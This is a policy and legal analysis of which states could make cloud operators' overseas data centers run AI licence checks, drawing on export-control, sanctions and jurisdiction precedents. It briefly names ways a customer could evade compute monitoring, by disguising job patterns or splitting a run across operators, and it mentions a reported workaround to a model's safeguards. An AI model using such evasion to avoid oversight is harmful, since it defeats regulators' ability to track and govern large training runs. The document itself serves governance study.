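# Who can require a cloud company's overseas data centers to enforce an AI licence

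## Licence checks at overseas data centers and the states that could require them

An AI licence would be an official permission that a developer needs before training or running an AI model above a set level of computing power or capability. No international AI licence existed in December 2026. If governments created one, they would need a way to find out who was training large models and to stop those without a licence. One option is to require licence checks at data centers, the buildings where developers train and run such models on specialized chips. A data center would have to confirm that a customer holds a valid licence, refuse service if not, and keep or report records.

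Many data centers are in one country but controlled by a company in another. The operator is the company that runs the data center and can grant or cut off access to its computers, whoever owns the building. The host state is where the data center is located. The headquarters state is the home of the operator's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. These two states may disagree about whether to require a licence check, or about which customers should pass it. Nobody has yet applied an international AI licence across a border, so working out which state could require the check means reasoning by analogy from export controls, sanctions, data law and older treaties.

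### How a licence check would work

The proposal to use cloud companies in this way comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which built on earlier suggestions for customer identity checks. The paper gives cloud companies four roles: securing the models and data they hold, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting or ending access. A licence check involves the last three. The paper's examples of enforcement include restricting customers who lack a licence and refusing to deploy an unlicensed model.

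Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, joined by fast networks, and the upfront cost is so high that developers often rent. A small number of operators therefore deal with many of the developers a regulator would want to watch, and they can tell from the size of an order which customers matter. Operators can also adjust or withdraw access at any time, which makes regulating through them more flexible than banning chip exports. Heim and colleagues compared the operators' role with that of banks, which must identify customers, keep records and block illicit payments. The steps are similar, but a bank knows the amount of every transfer, while an operator has to estimate the size and purpose of a computing job from the outside.

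A check would begin by identifying the customer. Operators already hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the network addresses they log in from, though customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggested applying "enhanced due diligence", a practice from finance, to the few customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. In finance, the bank looks for the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. Without this step, an operator would know only which company signed the contract.

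Next the operator would measure the job. The simplest estimate multiplies the capacity of the hardware by the time the customer has it:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. At 34 percent utilization, 40,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second perform about 1.06 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is just above the 10^26 at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Operators can calculate this total from billing data, which customers can hardly falsify. But it is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the chips could have trained several small models or served a finished model to the public during that time.

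Telling those uses apart requires more detailed data, such as power draw and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software trained on this kind of data distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt the figure would hold in a commercial data center, where jobs and hardware vary more, and think even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job's pattern, or split the job among several operators so that each records a total below the threshold. Operators would therefore need to log the rate of computing as well as the total, and perhaps share some information with one another.

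Verifying a licence is relatively simple. The operator compares the customer's proof of approval with the identity and job on record. Checking compliance with the licence's conditions is harder. For instance, an operator cannot confirm what training data a customer uses without looking at the customer's code and data, which cloud contracts generally rule out. Confidential computing, a set of chip features that can prove a fact about a job without exposing the rest, might one day make these checks possible, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

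Operators' strongest enforcement power is refusing service. They already close accounts, and they could also slow a job or cap the number of chips while a regulator investigates. In 2024 they could not stop one particular model while leaving the rest of the account running, again because they could not see the code. Throughout, the operator would keep records of who used how much computing power and when, and hand over what the law required. A conflict of interest remains where the operator and the developer are the same firm or close partners, as at Google or between Microsoft and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues recommended additional outside scrutiny for those cases.

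A good deal of computing power depends on how the law applies across borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public information up to the third quarter of 2024 to study 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of total investment value, which the study used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 56 percent of value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of total value, probably an undercount. The estimates are loose because the researchers could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the value. They also counted a company as an operator if it either ran the facility or sold cloud services from it, so the 48 percent may include firms that could not cut off an individual customer.

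### Making a rule and carrying it out

International lawyers divide a state's legal authority, or jurisdiction, by what the state is doing. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct, including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out those rules by force, which a state may use in another state's territory only with that state's consent. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) discusses a third category, jurisdiction to adjudicate, which is the authority of courts and tribunals to apply law to people and things.

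The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which the International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, took as the starting point for its survey of the field. A French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, and Turkish nationals died. When the French ship reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted one of the ship's officers. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it, but has wide freedom to apply its law at home to events elsewhere.

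A state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. When Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 to put him on trial in Israel, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Under the same principle, a state could pass a law requiring licence checks at a data center abroad and, if the company ignored it, collect a fine from the company's assets at home. It would need the host state's consent to send inspectors into the building or police to disconnect the machines. The company could still challenge the fine if the state had no legal ground for making the rule, because, according to the International Law Commission, a state can validly enforce a rule only if it had the power to make it.

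Richardson and colleagues make a related distinction between claiming jurisdiction over a data center and controlling it. Several governments can claim jurisdiction at once, but whether any of them can restrict the use of the computers depends on its enforcement power, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

### The accepted grounds for making a rule

A state needs some connection to the conduct it wants to regulate. The American Law Institute, a private body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, calls this a "genuine connection" in the 2018 edition of its influential summary of the law, the Restatement. Criddle's *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) reviews the recognized kinds of connection, four of which matter most for a licence check.

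Territory is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* extends this to conduct that takes place there only "in substantial part". Some territorial links may be too weak to count. Ryngaert questions, for example, whether clearing a dollar payment through a US bank account is enough to bring the transaction under US law. The same doubt would arise if a state's only link to a training run were that some of the data passed through cables on its territory.

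Under the nationality ground, a state may regulate its own nationals wherever they act, and the International Law Commission includes corporations among them. A company usually has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed, though in some legal systems its nationality depends instead on where it is managed.

The effects ground covers conduct that has a substantial effect inside the state, even if all of it happened abroad. The United States has used this ground mainly in competition law, against considerable foreign opposition. In a 1993 case that Ryngaert recounts, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in Britain whose dealings had hurt American insurers, although Britain already regulated those companies. This precedent fits licence checks poorly. Price-fixing damages a particular market, and a court can examine the damage afterwards.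 The harm from an unlicensed model would lie in the future and might occur anywhere, so many states could invoke the ground, but few could show a substantial effect before training began.

Finally, the protective ground lets a state act against foreigners abroad whose conduct is directed against its security or, in the 1987 wording, "a limited class of other state interests". Governments have stretched it in recent decades to deal with terrorism. To use it for a licence check, a state would have to explain why training a model without permission is directed against that state in particular. Criddle lists two more grounds, harm to a state's nationals abroad and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and genocide. The first has the same difficulty as the effects ground, and the second does not cover unlicensed AI training.

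More than one state will often have a valid ground for jurisdiction, and no general rule settles which state prevails. The 1987 Restatement took the position that international law forbade a state to regulate where doing so would be unreasonable in light of other states' interests. The 2018 Restatement found too little state practice to support that rule, and kept reasonableness only as a principle for US courts interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice is insufficient but would derive a similar limit from broader principles such as non-intervention and proportionality.

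Criddle goes further and argues that a state violates another people's right to self-determination when it imposes laws on them that they have not accepted, even if it has one of the recognized grounds for jurisdiction. Criddle presents this as a challenge to the conventional view that such a ground is enough. The argument would generally still allow a state to apply rules to its own nationals abroad, or rules that the other people had accepted by treaty.

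### Branches, subsidiaries and rented space

How far a state can regulate a cloud company abroad on the ground of nationality depends on the legal form of the company's overseas operation. If the company opens a branch, the overseas data center is legally part of the parent company, so an order from the headquarters state to the company covers it directly. The host state can also give the company orders about what it does in that state's territory, so the same company may face two sets of instructions.

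A subsidiary is a separate company, usually formed under the host state's law, which makes it a national of that state. The headquarters state can still order the parent to influence the subsidiary through its shareholder votes, its power to replace directors, and its control of software and accounts that the whole group shares. But the order is addressed to the parent, and the subsidiary's directors have their own duties under local law, which may conflict with the order.

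Operators also rent space in buildings that other firms own, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord typically provides power, cooling and guarded doors, while the tenant controls the servers and the customer accounts. Only the tenant can identify the customer, measure the job and close a single account. The landlord could cut power to a room, but that would stop every customer's work there. A host state that wanted a licence check would therefore have to impose it on the tenant, with the landlord as a crude fallback. If the landlord's parent company were from a third country, that country would also have a nationality claim over the parent. Heim and colleagues treat the company, rather than the building, as the thing to regulate.

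### A US cloud company, a Malaysian data center and a Singapore customer

In a hypothetical case, a US cloud company owns a subsidiary formed in Malaysia, which operates a data center there. The subsidiary rents a cluster of US-designed chips to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The Singapore company wants to train a model above the licence threshold but has no licence. Its engineers would access the chips remotely, without taking possession of them, so no hardware would cross a border when training began.

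| State | Connection | Possible ground | Whom it could address on that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (host state) | The data center and chips are on its territory, and the operator is a Malaysian company | Territory; nationality | The operator, any landlord, and the customer as a user of the machines |
| United States (headquarters state) | The operator's ultimate parent is a US company | Nationality | The US parent |
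| Singapore | The customer is a Singapore company and may direct the training from there | Nationality; territory | The customer |
| China | The customer's ultimate parent is a Chinese company and may make decisions there | Nationality; territory | The customer's parent |
| Any state the model might harm, including those above | Damage or a security threat at home from training or use abroad | Effects; protection of vital interests | The operator or the customer |

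The duty to obtain an AI licence and the duty to check for one fall on different companies. Singapore can use nationality to require its own company to obtain a licence, and China can do the same with that company's parent. Neither can use nationality to require a Malaysian operator to check for one. If the US company had opened a branch in Malaysia instead of a subsidiary, the operator would be a US company, and the United States could require the check directly. The United States might also claim authority over the cluster because the chips are of American origin, though this basis does not fit neatly under any of the classic grounds for jurisdiction.

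## Orders from the headquarters state to the parent company

A headquarters state cannot send inspectors into an overseas data center without the host state's consent, but it usually has power over the parent company's directors, head office and bank accounts. It can order the parent to make the data center refuse customers who lack an AI licence, and punish the parent at home if the data center still serves them. In the Malaysian example, the US government would order the American cloud company to change what its Malaysian subsidiary does.

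### From a law at home to a refusal abroad

A licence law would have to define which parts of a corporate group it binds. US sanctions usually apply to "US persons". As Li explains in *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2022), that term covers US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches. If the licence law copied this definition, a US company's branch in Malaysia would have to run the licence check, but a Malaysian subsidiary would not. Congress could cover the subsidiary by extending the law to any foreign company that Americans own or control. It could instead make the parent liable whenever a company it controls serves an unlicensed customer.

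The parent would then need to change the subsidiary's conduct. It could write the licence check into the group's standard customer terms, require headquarters to approve any contract above a set number of chips, and use its votes as shareholder to replace directors who refused to cooperate. A law could make these steps compulsory by requiring the parent to adopt a policy, audit its subsidiaries and report failures. The regulator could then also inspect the parent's compliance in the headquarters state before any violation took place.

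Penalties would give the parent a reason to comply, and they could also apply to individual managers. A section of the US sanctions rules on Iran, reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbids US persons anywhere to approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreigner's transaction that would be illegal for an American. Under a similar licence law, an American executive who approved the Singapore company's contract would be liable even if they worked in Kuala Lumpur. The subsidiary could serve the customer only by keeping its American staff out of the decision.

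The parent may also be able to cut off the customer directly. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) says that US cloud companies hold most of the controls that worry foreign governments, including those over accounts, updates and encryption. If the parent manages customer accounts centrally, its staff in the United States could suspend the customer's account, and the machines in Malaysia would stop accepting that customer's commands. No US official would have to enter Malaysia, and the subsidiary's directors might learn of the decision only afterwards.

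In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Officials feared that a reported way around one model's safeguards created serious cybersecurity risks. Chavez recounts that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, and the government later reversed the order. This is a close precedent for remote control, because an order to a company at home stopped a service abroad. It is a weaker precedent for a licence check, which would require the company to refuse some customers and keep serving the rest.

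### Branches, subsidiaries and corporate nationality

The headquarters state has a strong legal basis for giving orders to a foreign branch, since the branch is part of a company with that state's nationality. The branch may still face legal trouble where it operates. In 1986 the United States froze Libyan assets, including dollar deposits at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The Libyan depositor sued in London, and the English court ordered the bank to pay because English law governed the account. Li cites the case as an example of the conflicts that US rules for foreign branches have caused. A customer cut off by a cloud company's branch could bring a similar claim.

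Whether a subsidiary shares its parent's nationality is a harder question. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1970 decision in *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium had sued Spain over Spain's treatment of a Canadian company whose shareholders, Belgium said, were mostly Belgian. The Court held that the right to claim for the company's losses belonged to the state under whose law the company was formed and where it had its registered office. That state was Canada, so Belgium lost. By this test, the Malaysian subsidiary is Malaysian even if Americans own all its shares. The European Union takes the same approach in its sanctions. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) quotes an EU regulation on cyberattacks that covers companies "incorporated or constituted under the law of a Member State".

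*Barcelona Traction* concerned which state could seek compensation for harm to a company, and the Court did not have to decide which states could regulate one. Governments and scholars have since applied its test to regulation. This extension is reasonable, but it does not settle whether a state may regulate a foreign subsidiary by giving orders to its parent.

Under section 414 of the American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement, a state may regulate the foreign branches of its companies for limited purposes. It may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because its own nationals own or control that company, but it may instruct the parent on group-wide matters such as accounting and disclosure to investors. In exceptional cases it may also give either company orders about the subsidiary's other activities, although an order to the subsidiary needs a stronger justification than an order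 to the parent. Meessen (1988) notes in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement* that the section applies to any regulation that relies on the links between parent and subsidiary, such as export controls or banking supervision.

Whether a case is exceptional depends, among other things, on how essential the rule is to a major national interest, whether the program can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries, and whether the rule conflicts with the host state's law or policy. The case for covering subsidiaries is strong for a licence check, because the rule would accomplish little at home if a developer could avoid it by renting chips from the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Whether the check conflicted with the host state's law or policy would vary by country. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* also lists general factors for judging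 whether a regulation is reasonable, including how far other states regulate the same activity and how widely they accept the need to regulate it. An American order would therefore be easier to defend if many countries had adopted AI licences. These tests carry less weight outside the United States now that the 2018 Restatement has dropped reasonableness as a rule of international law.

Li questions whether it should matter if a rule addresses the parent or the subsidiary. A US regulation bars foreign companies that Americans own or control from doing business with Iran. Many scholars consider this unlawful, because the foreign companies are neither American nor in the United States. Li imagines a second rule that would penalize a US company if any foreign company it controlled did the same business. That rule appears to be an ordinary use of territorial power over a company at home, yet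 it would have the same result, because the parent would order its subsidiaries to stop. One could reply that the Iran regulation might let the United States punish the foreign company directly. Li answers that this difference concerns enforcement, while both rules regulate the same conduct abroad. In any case, the Iran regulation penalizes only the parent.

Li concludes that legality should depend on the circumstances and not on "smart wording". A comment on section 414 similarly treats the formal addressee as one factor among several. The argument does not show that a state may freely regulate through parents, because treating both rules consistently could also mean that both are unlawful. Li regards the question as unresolved in customary international law. A legislature drafting a licence law would still have good reason to address the parent alone, because the law would attract less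 protest and any penalties would fall on assets that the headquarters state can reach.

The United States has gone further than other governments in applying its rules to companies' foreign subsidiaries. Under the dominant reading, EU sanctions cover the foreign branches of EU companies but not subsidiaries formed outside the EU. Li notes possible exceptions if the subsidiary is the parent's alter ego or if the parent uses it to evade sanctions. An AI licence law on the usual EU model would not cover a European cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary.

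### The Cuba and Iran rules

The United States has regulated foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans since at least 1942, when the Treasury extended wartime trade restrictions to them. The US embargo on Cuba has relied on the same idea since the 1960s. *The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992*, by Wong, traces the embargo's history, which shows how much such a rule depends on the host states. The 1963 regulations let foreign subsidiaries other than banks do some business with Cuba if it involved no American goods, dollars, credit or transport. Treasury officials monitored this trade and warned that they would reconsider the exemption if the volume became substantial.

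Canada objected to these limits in the 1970s. In February 1975 the Ford administration allowed the Canadian subsidiary of Litton Industries, a California company, to sell Cuba $500,000 worth of office furniture, to avoid a clash with the Canadian government. Later that year the Treasury began to license trade with Cuba by subsidiaries in countries whose law required or policy favored such trade. For seventeen years this exception let the United States keep its claim of authority over foreign subsidiaries without forcing them to choose between two governments. Congress ended the licences in 1992, and Canada and Britain then ordered the subsidiaries on their territory not to comply. An AI licence law could include a similar exception for data centers in countries that run an equivalent check.

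The Cuba rules allow the United States to punish the foreign subsidiary itself. In 2014 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions agency, took action against CWT B.V., a Dutch travel company whose business units, mostly outside the United States, had provided services for travel to and from Cuba. OFAC reasoned that CWT had come under US jurisdiction in 2006, when Americans acquired a majority of its shares. CWT settled for almost $6 million, so no court ruled on that reasoning. Li points out that neither the Netherlands nor France, where CWT had its global headquarters, protested. The company's French arm had already told its staff to obey the embargo, and it dismissed two regional directors over the breach.

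In its Iran sanctions, Congress chose to penalize the parent company. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) implemented a statute from that year and added a ban on certain transactions by foreign companies that Americans own or control. The ban, as codified, covers "knowingly engaging in any transaction, directly or indirectly," with Iran's government or anyone under its jurisdiction, if the transaction would be illegal for a US person. The ban applies only if the subsidiary acts knowingly, but the parent is strictly liable for the violation, so the government does not have to prove that the parent was at fault.

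The United States suspended much of this ban after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It issued a general licence to the foreign companies concerned, which implied that they still needed American permission. The Trump administration revoked the licence in June 2018. European governments had similar sanctions on Iran when the ban began in 2012, and they did not protest. They objected strongly in 2018, after European companies had started investing there again. Li infers that their reactions reflected foreign policy and business interests more than a settled view of the law. If that is right, host states would probably raise legal objections to an American licence check only if they disagreed with its aims.

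These rules are a close precedent in legal form for a licence check run through parent companies, but the check would require different work. A subsidiary can comply with an embargo by refusing customers connected with one country. For a licence check, it would have to investigate every customer who rents enough computing power to train a large model, including customers with no connection to any hostile state.

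### The 1982 Soviet pipeline dispute

Allied governments resisted most openly in the dispute over a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan announced sanctions on the Soviet Union. In June 1982 the administration extended them to equipment that companies outside the United States supplied for the pipeline. The order covered foreign subsidiaries of US companies, as well as goods that contained American parts or used licensed American technology.

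The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, replied in August that applying the order to subsidiaries had no basis in international law. It argued that the United States had no territorial authority over companies operating in Europe and, citing *Barcelona Traction*, that these companies were not American nationals either. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its pipeline equipment despite the US order. The US government then barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology.

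A Dutch court considered the legal question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Sensor, a Dutch company under American ownership, had agreed to sell a French company geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the US order, and the buyer sued. On September 17 the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to carry out the contract.

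The court considered several possible grounds for the American order and rejected them all. Nationality did not justify the order, because Sensor was a Dutch company. The protective ground failed because the embargo served American foreign policy and did not address the kind of threat to the state that this ground covers. The court also could not see how a sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union directly affected US territory. A single lower-court judge made the ruling in urgent proceedings, which limits its authority, but it is one of the few judgments in which a European court relied on international law to reject control through ownership. Li finds that European courts more often settle these disputes under contract law or the rules on which country's law applies.

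A court that followed *Sensor* would also reject nationality as a basis for requiring a licence check. Supporters of the check could make a stronger argument about security because, unlike a shipment of geophones, an unlicensed model might be able to do damage in the United States. They would still have to show that the threat was specific enough.

*Sensor* also shows the risk of refusing a customer after signing a contract. Some later decisions went the same way. In 2014 a court in Hamburg ordered an insurer to pay for damage to Iranian goods. The insurer had joined a US corporate group and refused to pay because of US sanctions. A London court reached the opposite result in 2019, in the case of a British borrower that had stopped paying interest because the lender's owner was under US sanctions. The loan agreement allowed the borrower to withhold payment to comply with a mandatory provision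 of law, and the court held that this wording covered the US sanctions. Cloud companies could protect their subsidiaries similarly by making a valid AI licence a condition of service in every large contract.

In an older case, a French court did more than order payment or delivery. In the 1960s the US Treasury told the American parent of Fruehauf, a French truck-trailer maker, to stop a sale of goods that would end up in China. The French directors, a minority on Fruehauf's board, went to court, which put a temporary administrator in charge of the company so that the sale could go ahead. Li reports that the judges weighed the interests of the American shareholders against the likely loss of 600 jobs. A host state's court could therefore suspend the parent's control of its subsidiary, which an order to the parent relies on. It could do this faster at a data center that local staff could run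 alone than at one that depended on software in the United States.

The pipeline dispute ended through diplomacy. Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, after announcing an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, and the pipeline went ahead. The two sides never settled whether the United States had the right to give orders to the subsidiaries.

### How much computing power the parents control

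An order to US parent companies can reach only the data centers that those companies run. Data centers run by US companies account for an estimated 48 percent of data center investment outside the United States. The estimate comes from a dataset that Richardson and colleagues assembled from public sources. In mid-2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". Where the tool gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They then recorded 26 variables for each project from the original news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked by hand any further details that a program had extracted. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

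The researchers would have preferred to count chips or measure computing power directly, but few projects publish those figures. They used investment as a substitute on the assumption that a project with twice the money has about twice the computing power. A plain count of projects would have been worse, because a small server room and a campus with several buildings would each count once. The choice makes a large difference to the result, as their figures show:

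| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, inside and outside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other host countries' own companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

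The largest uncertainty comes from projects whose operator is unidentified. US companies account for about 75 percent of investment in projects with a known operator. Their share of total investment would be 48 percent if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84 percent if all of them were. Many of the unidentified projects may be plans for which nobody had yet announced an operator.

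Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. If US-operated data centers cost 25 percent more than others for the same computing power, 48 percent of the investment would buy only about 42 percent of the computing power. If US companies instead got 25 percent more computing power per dollar, their share would be about 54 percent. The dataset also lacks investment figures for many projects, and it stops before the large AI data center projects of 2025 and 2026.

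The study's broad definition of an operator adds to the uncertainty. Its starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to other companies, though the researchers checked each case by hand and left out companies that provided only money or hardware. US companies had some role in projects worth 68 percent of the investment, 20 percentage points more than the share they operated. In those additional projects they were owners, funders or suppliers but not operators, and an order to the parent would have much less force.

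Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States has a claim over about 76 percent of the world's computing power. They start from a market research estimate that 54 percent is on US territory and add 48 percent of the remainder (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76). The 54 percent comes from a survey of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the biggest cloud companies use, so it may not hold for other computing power. The total also combines domestic data centers, where US law applies directly, with foreign ones, where the United States would depend on a parent company's cooperation and might face resistance from the host state.

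Measured by project value, US companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator. US orders to parent companies would have little effect there unless the unidentified operators turned out to be American.

### Joint ventures, trustees and sovereign clouds

Companies can arrange their ownership so that an order to the parent reaches less of the business. The US statute on Iran, titled *Liability of parent companies for violations of sanctions by foreign subsidiaries*, counts a foreign company as American-controlled if a US person holds more than half its equity or a majority of its board seats. A US cloud company could avoid both tests by putting a data center in a joint venture and giving a local partner half the shares and half the board seats. But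 the statute also covers US persons who control a company's actions, policies or personnel decisions in some other way. It would probably cover a US company that chose the joint venture's managers and ran its customer accounts.

If the US company gave up this control as well, the joint venture would fall outside such a law. The United States could still forbid the American partner to supply software, staff or support to a data center that served unlicensed customers. This would put pressure on the venture, but the venture could continue for as long as its existing systems worked. The American partner might also lose the ability to see who the customers were.

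Microsoft tried a different arrangement in Germany. In 2016 it opened a version of its cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee for customers' data. Microsoft could reach the data only with permission from the trustee or the customer. The aim was to protect customers from foreign demands for data, not to keep their service running, which still depended on software from Microsoft. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for this cloud in 2018 and closed it in 2021.

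Later products are called "sovereign cloud", a loose term for services that limit a foreign government's power over the customer's systems. They differ considerably in what the parent company still controls. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own governance, and EU residents run it. Microsoft has promised European oversight of its operations, encryption keys held by customers, and legal challenges to any order to suspend its European services. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to suspend those services. Google offers data centers run by local partners and a cloud that can operate with no connection to outside networks.

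Chavez argues that none of these products can prevent a cut-off, because a sanctions order overrides any contract, but that they can slow one down and make it harder to hide. Their effect on a licence check would depend on who could close an account. Amazon's local staff work for a subsidiary of an American parent, which could replace their managers. Encryption keys held by the customer would protect the data, but the operator could still switch off the machines. The keys could also make it harder to learn what the customer was doing with the machines.

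Orders would be hardest to enforce at a disconnected cloud run by a local partner. The American parent could not suspend one customer remotely and could only threaten to withhold updates and support from the entire facility. This might still work over time, since the system would become less secure and harder to repair, but a three-month training run could finish well before then.

European governments may push more customers toward such structures. In 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort cloud services into four levels and require government agencies to use higher levels for sensitive work. Services at the highest level would have to be free of interference from outside the EU throughout their supply chain. Chavez doubts that European ownership would be enough, since a European operator may still rely on American chips, software and updates.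 Those dependencies would give the United States other ways to apply pressure, even without a parent company to order.

### Two disputed cut-offs

In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision to disconnect him. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to remove Khan or lose Microsoft's service entirely.

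If that reporting is right, Microsoft could get the result by threatening the customer, without touching the account itself. European staff or a separate European board might have delayed the threat or brought a legal challenge to the order, but Microsoft, as a US company, would still have had to obey the sanctions. If a European partner had run the email on a disconnected system, Microsoft could have ended its support, but the email would have kept working while the court looked for another supplier. The same kind of threat could help enforce a licence check. A US parent with no technical control over a local partner could threaten to stop supplying software to the partner unless it dropped an unlicensed customer. The comparison is only partial, because the sanctions named one man, Khan, and nobody had to work out what he was using the computers for.

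The dispute between Microsoft and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, arose from European Union sanctions rather than a US order. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which is about 49 percent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, in July 2025. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's access to email and other services. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the sanctions, that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Nayara had paid for its licences. It sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled, and said that it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

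Neither the United States nor India had asked Microsoft to suspend service to Nayara, its customer in India. Microsoft apparently did so because its large EU subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions. A sovereign cloud designed to keep out American orders would therefore not have helped Nayara. An Indian operator with no business in Europe would have had less reason to suspend the service, and Nayara could have relied on a local contract.

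## The host state's power over data centers on its territory

Unlike the headquarters state, the host state can send its own inspectors into a data center. Its courts can fine the operator and order staff to hand over records, and its police can seize the servers. The government can also revoke the operator's permits or order the electricity company to disconnect the site. The host state needs no other state's consent to do any of this, though its constitution and any investment treaties it has signed may require fair procedures or compensation.

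Malaysia, for example, could require every company that rents out large clusters of AI chips on its territory to check that its customers have an AI licence. The law would apply equally to the American company's subsidiary, a branch or a Chinese competitor. An inspector would ask the subsidiary for the Singapore company's AI licence and a record of its computing use. If the customer had no licence, the regulator would order the subsidiary to suspend the account. If the subsidiary refused, the regulator could fine it or prosecute its directors. As a last resort, it could cut the site's power, though a government would hesitate if banks or hospitals also used the site.

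Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins suggest in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that control over computing could help states that have no other means of enforcing AI rules. The United States has authority over many of the leading developers, and the European Union has a market that developers want to sell to. Malaysia has data centers but much less of either kind of leverage.

### Approvals that could carry a licence check

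Operators already need several approvals from the host state, and a government could make the licence check a condition of one of them. The earliest are planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. Nobody can run a data center without a building and power, so the government has considerable leverage, but its planning law may not allow such a condition. In England, local authorities grant permission under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and the courts require any condition to serve a planning purpose. A duty to vet customers has little to do with land use, so Parliament would probably have to create it in a separate law.

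Electricity rules are more useful for finding data centers large enough to train a frontier model. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires sites that demand at least 500 kilowatts of power to report their energy and water use, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 40,000 would need 28 megawatts before cooling, or 56 times the reporting threshold. A regulator with similar data could therefore identify these large sites, but not who was using them. It would also need to enforce the reporting duty, because A&O Shearman describes compliance with the EU rule as low.

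Customs officials can control the chips themselves. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but on July 14, 2025 it began requiring a permit to export American ones. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), applied the permit to all exports of these chips and to shipments passing through the country. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on the control list. The section requires at least 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will be misused.

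Law firms describe a narrower duty than the ministry's announcement suggests. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that Section 12 deals with goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. On the firms' reading, the ministry's directive requires notice only from exporters who know or suspect that someone may misuse the chips. The directive also covers computers that contain the chips and some information security equipment, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*.

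The Malaysian permit does not affect remote access, so the Singapore company could train its model without one. The permit could still support a licence check indirectly, because an operator might need the ministry's approval to ship its chips elsewhere to avoid the check. Malaysia could also introduce import permits and grant them only to operators that agreed to check their customers.

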